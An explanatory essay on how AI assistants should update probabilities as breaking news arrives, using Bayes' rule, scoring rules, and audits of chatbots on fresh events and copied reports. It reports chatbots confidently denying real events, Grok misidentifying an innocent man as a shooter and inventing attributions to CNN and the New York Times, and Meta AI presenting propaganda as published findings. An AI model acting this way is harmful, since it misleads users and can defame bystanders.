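# How AI assistants should revise beliefs as noisy breaking news arrives

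## What it means to revise a belief when news arrives

Belief updating means adjusting a probability in light of new evidence. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need to do this when people ask them about events that are still unfolding. Early reports of such events are often wrong, and outlets copy one another and then issue corrections, so an assistant needs a way to decide how much a given report should change its answer.

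During a breaking story, an assistant has to say what has already happened and forecast what will happen. Suppose a newspaper prints a rumour that a country's finance minister is about to resign. If a user asks whether she has resigned, there is already an answer, which the assistant has to work out from incomplete reports. If another user asks whether she will be gone by the end of March, nobody can know yet, so the most useful reply is a probability. An assistant can easily do one of these tasks well and the other badly. It might correctly say she is still in office but treat her departure as nearly certain, or it might give a sensible forecast but describe an expected resignation as one that has already happened.

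Probability can describe uncertainty about both past and future events. Someone who has not yet heard the result of yesterday's vote is about as uncertain of it as of the result of tomorrow's, even though yesterday's is already settled.

### Degrees of belief

Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly a person should believe things and how evidence should change that, starts by treating belief as a matter of degree. Bayesian philosophers call these degrees "credences", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, and write them as numbers, so 80% confidence in a claim is a credence of 0.8. An observer can only go on the number a language model gives, so "belief" here means the probability that a person or model states for a claim and implies nothing about inner states.

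In the minister example, a forecaster who has seen no relevant news considers the question "Will the finance minister leave office by 31 March?" on 1 January and answers 20%. This is the *prior*, the probability before the new evidence. When the rumour appears, the forecaster has to get from the prior to the *posterior*, the probability after taking the rumour into account.

A forecaster can imagine 100 versions of the coming three months. The minister leaves in 20 of them and stays in 80. Suppose a rumour like this one surfaces in 6 of the 20 versions where she leaves (30%) and in 8 of the 80 where she stays (10%). Once the rumour has surfaced, the forecaster can discard the 86 versions without it. The minister leaves in 6 of the remaining 14, or about 43%.

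Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the principle of conditionalization, the forecaster sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The ratios between the surviving possibilities stay the same because they all fit the news equally well. If one was twice as probable as another before the news, it still is afterwards.

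### Bayes' rule in odds form

There is a quicker way to do the same sum. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the rumour that is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Bayes' rule, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* sets out in this form, connects them by a single multiplication:

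$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The rumour multiplies the odds that the minister will go by 3, from 0.25 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. The rumour has raised the probability by 23 percentage points, but the minister is still more likely to stay.

Many people are surprised that she is still more likely to stay. A rumour three times as likely if she is leaving as if she is staying is fairly strong evidence, but the prior odds were four to one that she stays. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses the same numbers for a medical test. One patient in five has the disease, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has a 43% chance of being sick.

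Arbital also points out that only the ratio matters. A positive result from a test that comes back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy is as informative as one from the 90%-and-30% test. Readers easily miss this when a news source's record sounds impressive. Suppose a gossip column runs a resignation rumour about every minister who later resigns, but also about 90% of those who stay. Its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, about 1.1, so its rumour should move the forecaster only from 20% to 22%.

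Contrary evidence uses the same formula, with a ratio below one. If the minister's office issues a denial that is half as likely if she is leaving as if she is staying, the odds fall from 0.75 to 0.375 and the probability to 27%. This multiplication assumes that each report carries its own information, which a copied report does not. The essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* (Read the Sequences) contrasts this habit with the all-or-nothing style of public debate, in which a single contrary fact either destroys a theory or has to be explained away. A forecaster at 43% can lower the estimate after the denial and still think she may well resign.

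Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, and philosophers disagree about whether anything does. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is internally coherent. Objective Bayesians also require it to be free of bias, by which they roughly mean that it should spread belief evenly unless there is a reason not to. The prior affects how far a forecaster should move. One who began at 5% should go to 14% on hearing the rumour, and one who began at 50% should go to 75%. These updates are 9 and 25 points, yet both give the rumour the correct weight. The size of an update in percentage points is therefore not enough to tell whether someone overreacted.

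### Reacting too little and too much

*Underreaction* means moving a belief less than the evidence warrants, and *overreaction* means moving it more. The standard of comparison is the Bayesian update. A forecaster who starts with a prior of 20% and hears the rumour has underreacted if they move to 25% and overreacted if they move to 80%.

Running Bayes' rule backwards shows how large these errors are. Someone who moves from 20% to 25% is treating the rumour as only 1.3 times more likely if she is leaving than if she is staying, while someone who moves from 20% to 80% is treating it as 16 times more likely, when the true figure is 3. Researchers often summarise this comparison in one number. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) fitted a "reaction-intensity" parameter to people's answers in an experiment, where one matches Bayes' rule and anything higher is overreaction.

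A belief can also move in the opposite direction to the Bayesian update, as it would if the forecaster responded to the rumour by dropping from 20% to 15%. Economists call this the backfire effect, and *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats it as a separate error from underreaction and overreaction.

The minister example is easy because it comes with a likelihood ratio of 3, and real headlines don't. Jhang (2026) ran into this problem in *Hearsay or Fact?*, which measured how far language models move their probabilities after reading one new sentence. The sentences came from a dataset in which people had marked whether each one strengthens or weakens a given hypothesis, but not by how much. Across 15 model set-ups, the probabilities moved in the marked direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Jhang rightly declined to say whether that was too much or too little, because the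 question can't be answered from the data.

### Why the outcome cannot settle it

We will know by 31 March whether the minister has left. Two standard measures use outcomes like this to judge forecasters.

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if she leaves and (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if she stays.

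A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 20 of every 100 events put at 20% occur. A calibrated forecaster can still fail to update. If one minister in five leaves in a typical quarter, a forecaster who says 20% about every minister and ignores all news is perfectly calibrated. With the rates assumed above, that forecaster's Brier score averages 0.160, which is worse than the 0.151 averaged by one who goes to 43% when a rumour appears and down to 16% when none does.

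The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But "expected" matters a great deal here. These are the scores of three forecasters who all heard the same rumour:

| Forecast after the rumour | Score if she leaves | Score if she stays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (underreaction) | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.277 |
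| 43% (Bayes' rule) | 0.327 | 0.184 | 0.245 |
| 80% (overreaction) | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.383 |

*The calculation uses 3/7 for 43%, and the last column takes 3/7 as the true chance that she leaves.*

The forecaster who correctly says 43% comes second whatever happens. The one who overreacted and said 80% wins easily if the minister leaves, and the one who barely moved and said 25% wins if she stays. The 43% forecast does best only on average, over many questions. It would take around 30 separate questions like this one before the gap in average score between 43% and 80% reached twice its standard error, a common rough test of whether a difference is more than luck. Telling 43% from 25% would take about 120.

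Other proper scores behave the same way. The forecasting site Metaculus bases its scoring on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. In its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect +28 points for forecasting 80% and −34 for forecasting 99%, although 99% earns more if the event occurs. Metaculus says that scores on individual questions are "not very informative".

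Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, apply the argument to updates. They imagine a forecaster who gives a 55% chance that OpenAI will release GPT-6 in 2025, then raises it to 70% after reading a credible hint of an announcement. If the release did come in 2025, scoring by the outcome would favour a model that had blindly guessed 100% from the start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A blind guess of 100% for 2025 would therefore have received the worst possible score, and the same guess for 2026 a perfect one, with no difference in the quality of the reasoning.

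Yuan and colleagues therefore compare each change in a model's forecast with the change in a *reference forecast*, which is the combined forecast of Metaculus users on the same question over the same period. If the crowd goes from 20% to 43% on the day of the rumour and a model goes from 20% to 25%, the model appears to have reacted too little, and researchers can see this without waiting until 31 March. But crowds make mistakes too. If a crowd habitually reacts too slowly, a correct model would appear to overreact. Yuan and colleagues accept this, and describe the crowd as a proxy for rational updating, not as the truth.

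### How a headline reaches a language model

A rumour must reach an assistant before the assistant can weigh it, and a language model has only two sources of knowledge. The first is training, during which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights end up storing a great deal of information about the world, but that knowledge stops growing when training ends. The second source is the *context*, the text available to the model while it answers, which consists of the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions and any documents that a search has fetched.

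Developers publish the date at which a model's training knowledge ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April, four months before that model's release. Even a model released on the morning of the minister's rumour would have no trace of it in its weights, so the rumour could reach it only through the context.

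A model still relies heavily on its training after it reads a headline. The headline contains the evidence, but it rarely mentions how often finance ministers leave within three months (the prior) or how often rumours like this one come true (the likelihood ratio). Unless a search finds these figures, the model has to draw them from training. Training may also conflict with the news. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the large volume of training data anchors a model to its old view, so a short news item shifts its forecast too little. Their experiments measured the forecasts but not the mechanism, so this explanation is a conjecture.

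Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude, the standing text placed in the context of every conversation in its Claude apps, shows the division in practice. The version of 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at May 2026. It also says that in June, US export controls forced the company to suspend two other models for several weeks, and adds that Claude knows of this "only from this notice". For news that no notice covers, Anthropic tells Claude to give its latest information from before the cutoff, warn that it may be out of date and point the user to web search. Without search, Claude should neither confirm nor deny a claim about events after the cutoff that it cannot verify.

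If a user without web search types that the finance minister has just resigned, the claim enters the assistant's context as one more report of unknown reliability. Web search, which Anthropic introduced in *Claude can now search the web* (2025), lets the assistant look for more reliable reports. It helps only if the assistant runs a search and the search returns pages newer than the event.

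## Noticing that something has happened: chatbots during breaking events

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's account of the test, which used the free default versions of the first three. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the question to the kind of confusion that sensational headlines and social media can cause. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the premise. Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Gemini avoided the mistake. Marcus heard about the results from Wired's executive editor.

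To answer correctly, a chatbot had to recognise that its training might be out of date, decide to search, find pages from that morning and accept what they reported. It could weigh one report against another only after these steps.

Training for the ChatGPT version that Wired used ended in September 2024, so the model would have had no record of Maduro's capture whether or not it had happened. In the terms of the previous section, the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. Those odds were presumably low, because the United States rarely seizes a sitting president, so a sceptical first guess was reasonable, but a flat denial was not. The question was also weak evidence that the capture had happened, since people seldom ask why a president has been captured unless they have read that he was.

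Google's Gemini had made the same error in 2025. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, asked chatbots why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini replied that no astronauts had been stuck and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

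### Why a chatbot that can search may not

Wired called the denials "expected behavior" for models whose training had ended long before. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. It put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?*, CJR, 2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

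Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so companies use automated routing, in which software decides from the question and its context whether to search. They do not disclose how this works. The software may wrongly treat the model's training as enough to answer a question. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud". The Tow Center explains that such a flag can lead a system to use less computation on a question and answer it from stale data.

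If routing systems do treat implausible questions this way, they will tend to fail on the biggest stories, because an unexpected event looks implausible given training data that predates it. This is an inference from one company's explanation. Outsiders also cannot rule out that ChatGPT searched on 3 January and found nothing useful, although Claude and Gemini evidently found useful results that morning. Either way, the Tow Center has a good case for calling the failure a product defect, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question calls for it, and users cannot see when it has failed to.

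### Repeating false early reports

A gunman killed the US activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. Some chatbots denied this event too. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a post from the next day in which Perplexity's X account said Kirk was "still alive". Grok, the chatbot built into X, called a genuine video of the shooting a "meme edit". CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok said Kirk was alive.

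Grok also repeated false claims about the shooter's identity. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities released the suspect's name. Grok described the shooter as a registered Democrat in Utah and attributed this to CNN and the New York Times, neither of which had reported it. The man it named was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto. Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest. The claim was gone by the next morning.

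These counts show that the errors happened but not how often, because nobody reported how many correct answers the same chatbots gave. They also show that searching more isn't enough, since a search would have corrected the claim that Kirk was alive but could also have turned up the rumours about the gunman. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had warned in June that false claims about fast-moving events can reach chatbots before accurate reporting exists. The next section covers how far to trust each page.

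### Errors of search and errors of reading

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of chatbots on fresh news. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected that day's articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model then turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions with five options, about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

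For a second test, the researchers altered one fact in questions drawn from the US and Canada service. One question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the figure in the article came from a different organisation. These questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". The researchers gave four of the chatbots 100 questions each.

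| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Spotted the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

*All six models are older than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.*

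The scores on ordinary questions are impressive, but the test was easy in several ways. When the researchers removed the answer options from a later day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. More importantly for the Maduro case, the researchers included the date in each question, switched on search, and requested sources. The chatbots therefore hardly had to notice for themselves that their knowledge was old, and one that scored 95% could still tell a user that Maduro was free.

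Turning search off gives an idea of how much a routing mistake lowers accuracy. On the US and Canada questions, accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51% to 61% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing, because many questions concerned familiar people and long-running stories. Grok 4 lost the most, going from about one error a day to 12 out of 25. xAI's published instructions for Grok state that it has "no strict knowledge cutoff", which is risky to tell a model that depends this heavily on search for current events. Suzgun and colleagues do not claim that such instructions explain the differences between chatbots, since the search systems and training differ too.

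They also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or body | 4.5% |
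| It misread the correct source | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Search accounts for more than 70% of the errors, and misreading for very few. These shares are approximate, because three language models did the sorting and agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of cases. An answer counted in the second row is not necessarily false. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues counted that as wrong because it did not match the article. During a breaking story, though, a related page with different details is often an older one, and the researchers suspect that many errors about time are hidden in this row.

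In about one in twelve of their errors, the chatbots found the news but overrode it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was one in five. In May 2025, for example, when Microsoft's Copilot was asked who the Pope was as part of the EBU study, it named Francis, then added in the same answer that he had died on 21 April.

### Sources that do not support the answer

A chatbot can also get a fact right but cite a page that does not contain it. In the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked for this. In May and June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then judged 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72%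 of its answers, compared with at most 24% for each of the others.

The 45% is compatible with the high scores that Suzgun and colleagues reported, because the journalists judged whole written answers on several criteria. They also tested earlier models, including GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

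The chatbots had particular trouble with stories that changed over time. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake was no longer breaking news by then, but its successive death tolls were all still online. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots combined articles published at different times into one misleading account.

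Published fact-checks help chatbots correct their errors, though not always. Since February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked chatbots neutrally worded questions just before it publishes an article on a false claim, and again afterwards. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and six from after. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real, then corrected themselves once the article was out. Two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

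Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from its list. OpenAI and Google both objected that it had used developer access instead of the consumer apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google checked, but it checked only after Full Fact had contacted it about the results. By then the website could draw on the published corrections, so the check is weak evidence of what the website would have told users on the first day.

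### Declining to answer or answering wrongly

A chatbot that declines to discuss recent events avoids spreading false reports about them, but is no help to the people asking. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots stopped declining as they gained web search. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the rate at which they declined fell from 31% to zero, while the rate at which they repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

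NewsGuard tests chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news. It asks about each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). These are harder conditions than most users create.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Declined | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
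| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

*The debunking figures for the two Augusts are what remains after subtracting the other columns.*

NewsGuard's headline omits that correct answers also increased, from 51% to 65%. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the August 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18*c* per hundred questions and the August 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35*c*. The later chatbots score higher only if *c* is below 0.82, so a user who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good should prefer the earlier ones.

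The same calculation gives a very different result for July 2025, when NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded far fewer false answers. July's chatbots beat those of August 2024 unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 12 points. The false-answer rate then rose by 15 percentage points in a single month, almost as much as the 17-point rise that NewsGuard reported for the year. With only ten claims in each test, the choice of claims matters a lot. The chatbots clearly stopped declining to answer, but how much less accurate they became is much less certain. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the false-answer rate at just over 28% in January 2026.

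Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions in mid-July about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. All six could search the web. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. But some of the stories dated back to December, and NewsGuard had already published fact checks on all of them, so the test is better evidence of how chatbots handle known falsehoods than of how they handle the first hours of a story.

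Auditors disagree on how to treat an honest "I don't know". NewsGuard includes declining to answer in its overall fail rate. When Suzgun and colleagues tested written answers, their graders marked "I could not find" responses as incorrect. The EBU study, by contrast, criticises chatbots for declining only 0.5% of questions. It cites OpenAI research that found that training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Tuning a chatbot to do well on the first two audits would teach it to guess.

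### A good provisional answer

An assistant can often avoid this choice by reporting what is known so far and how firmly. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) asks for sources for key claims and for the degree of certainty that the evidence warrants. For a breaking story, that means giving the time of the latest source, what someone has confirmed and who it was, what is only reported, and what would change the answer. Asked whether the finance minister from the earlier example has resigned, an assistant might reply:

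> No, as of 15:40 today she is still in office, according to a ministry statement from 14:10. One newspaper reported this morning that she plans to resign, citing unnamed colleagues. Two other outlets have repeated the story without adding sources of their own. A statement from her or the prime minister would change this answer.

Dating the information in an answer can help readers spot claims that used to be true. In the EBU study, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately cited a Canadian article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. If Copilot had given the article's date, the reader would have had a reason to check.

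Saying who confirmed a claim matters most when a mistake could hurt someone. On the day after Kirk's death, the right answer to "Who did it?" was that the authorities had not named a suspect. That answer should not include a name circulating on social media, even with a warning, because the warning does little to protect the person named.

Assistants also have to state their uncertainty early. NPR's test included a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI presented it as the findings of a French magazine, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

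An assistant that has not searched, or has found nothing, can still give an honest answer. Asked about Maduro, ChatGPT could have said that its training ended in September 2024 and that it could not tell whether he had been captured since. Perplexity came close by saying that its information ran to late 2025. But it then told the user that any reports of a capture were probably misinformation, a claim that information from 2025 could not support.

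## How much one report should move a belief

A search for news about the finance minister might return six pages: the newspaper's original rumour, four other outlets repeating it, and a denial from her office. After reading them, an assistant has to decide how far each should move its starting estimate of 20%.

### Where a likelihood ratio comes from

The rumour's likelihood ratio of 3 came from two assumed rates, which a forecaster could estimate from the newspaper's record. Suppose that in past quarters the paper covered 50 ministers who left and 200 who stayed, and that it ran resignation rumours about 15 of those who left (30%) and 20 of those who stayed (10%).

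A report from the paper should more than double the estimate, even though only 15 of those 35 rumours (43%) came true. A forecaster who dismissed the paper because it is wrong more often than right would ignore useful evidence.

The false-alarm rate is harder to find than the hit rate, because a rumour that comes to nothing leaves little trace. It also varies by subject, so a newspaper with excellent financial coverage may have a poor record on cabinet gossip.

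A language model usually has to guess both rates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compared two ways of asking for them. Asking for the logarithm of their ratio in one step produced inflated values that often pointed in the wrong direction. The model did better when asked separately how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The researchers also shrank each result towards "no effect", though they chose the amount of shrinkage using the same questions they scored.

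### Doubt about the source

A forecaster may not fully believe the newspaper's record. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* treats this as uncertainty about what produced the report. With probability $\tau$, the forecaster's trust, the source behaves as described. Otherwise some alternative process is at work. The forecaster averages the two before dividing:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\tau a_1 + (1-\tau)\, b_1}{\tau a_0 + (1-\tau)\, b_0}$$

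Here $a_1$ is the rate at which the source as described would publish the report if the claim is true, and $a_0$ is the rate if the claim is false. The corresponding rates for the alternative are $b_1$ and $b_0$.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the paper now prints whatever the minister's rivals tell it, in which case it would print the rumour 20% of the time whether or not she is leaving. The overall chance of seeing the rumour is then 25% if she is leaving and 15% if she isn't, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.67. The rumour therefore raises the forecaster's probability that she is leaving from 20% to 29% instead of 43%. This smaller update is right if the doubt is justified, though anyone who trusted the paper's record would call it underreaction.

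Doubt about an outlet matters more when the report is unusual for it. Suppose a cautious outlet would run this rumour 3% of the time if she were leaving and 1% if she were staying, so its ratio is also 3. With the same doubt, the ratio drops to 1.10 and the forecaster ends at only 21%. The alternative explains the report much better than the outlet's usual habits do, so trust in the outlet falls from 50% to about 7%. In the theory paper's example, someone gets a text asking for money, apparently from a sibling who nearly always phones, and reasonably suspects a scam.

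This way of reasoning has a drawback when the source is as reliable as its record suggests. Someone who is almost sure that the minister will stay finds the rumour surprising, doubts the newspaper and discounts its report. A colleague who is almost sure that she will go does the same with a denial. Under the model, both can become more confident on average in what they already believed, even though each applies Bayes' rule correctly to their own assumptions.

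### What early reports have in common

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a confident tone or a link to evidence helps pick out reliable early reports. It examined 330 Twitter conversations about rumours from nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Journalists who had followed the events judged that 159 of the conversations concerned true rumours and 68 false ones. The rumours in the other 103 were never settled.

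Before anyone had confirmed or debunked the rumours, 62% of tweets about the median false rumour expressed certainty, compared with 58% for the median true one. For tweets offering some evidence, such as a link or a picture, the figures were 89% and 85%. Certainty and evidence were both slightly more common for false rumours, so neither should raise a forecaster's estimate that a rumour is true. News organisations tended to support rumours confidently and with links, whether or not the rumours later proved true.

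About 70% of the settled conversations were about true rumours, but that figure is a poor prior for other stories. The researchers selected widely shared tweets, and often several conversations were about the same rumour.

### Five reports with one origin

If the forecaster treats the newspaper's rumour and its four repetitions as five independent reports, each multiplies the odds by 3. The odds go from 0.25 to about 61, a probability of 98%. But if the four outlets copied the newspaper, they would have run the story whether or not it was true. Their reports then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 43%.

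The mistake also makes later evidence look unimportant. The denial lowers the careful forecaster's estimate from 43% to 27%, but it lowers the estimate of the forecaster who counted five reports only from 98% to 97%.

News outlets often publish copied text. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. Of the 150 matching pairs they labelled, 52 came from news agencies, another 40 were shared between newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages.

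They then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, whom they had no prior knowledge of. Three identical copies of a report should be no more convincing than one.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
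| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

*Share of false claims that each model accepted as true. Each report named a different invented outlet.*

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note saying that the three reports were really one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the model overreacted to the note. The note should have left it near 64%. Instead, it treated the note as a warning about the story and rejected every claim, including the true ones in a parallel test. Different wording also persuaded it completely, though a reporter can reword an agency story in minutes without checking anything.

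A simple remedy is to remove copies before the model reads the evidence. In a simulated news stream, showing models only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied falsehoods they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, while reducing the share of true claims they accepted by about 4 points or less. However, copies can be hard to recognise. Text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Flagging later articles that added no new names, figures or quotations caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4, but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

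### Reports that are partly independent

Often the truth lies between these cases. Two reporters might each phone a different official, but both officials may have heard the same gossip. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for this. If the errors of $k$ reports have a correlation of $\rho$, the reports together are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

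independent reports. Applied to the five reports about the minister, it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Worth in independent reports | Probability that she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent confirmation and limits how much agreeing reports can add. At a correlation of 0.3, no number of agreeing reports is worth more than 3.3 independent ones, so even a thousand could not take the forecaster past about 91%. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. For three agreeing yes-or-no reports, each correct 65% of the time, the formula gives the equivalent of 1.88 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6. Exact calculations by Shao and colleagues give 1.70 and 1.27.

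Models then received sets of six reports from two sources, along with the prior, the reliability of each report and the degree of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly, counting three agreeing reports as 1.70 reports when the correlation was 0.3. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three pure copies as 2.9 reports, and GPT-6 Luna barely moved from the prior. Both smaller models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may explain part of the gap.

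Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source once. When one source's reports were independent, this instruction made Opus and Sol worse, raising their Brier score by 0.044 from about 0.13, because following it meant ignoring four of the six reports. The instruction did help Haiku when the reports were pure copies. Real headlines don't state how correlated they are, so an assistant's main task is to work out where each outlet got its information. The two larger models' success on this test is little evidence that they can do that.

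Two stories from one reporter are dependent, even if the reporter made fresh inquiries for each. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about the source's reliability. Suppose a reporter is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only half the time. The first report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 2.3. A second report that agrees multiplies them by only 1.75, because if the reporter is guessing, both reports are worthless.

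### Corrections

Unlike a denial, which adds new evidence, a retraction removes evidence already counted. If the newspaper withdraws its rumour because it misheard a source, the factor of 3 disappears and the estimate returns to 20%. The four copies should no longer count either, even if their publishers never update them. A forecaster who had counted each copy as separate evidence would remove only one of the five factors of 3 and still be at 95%.

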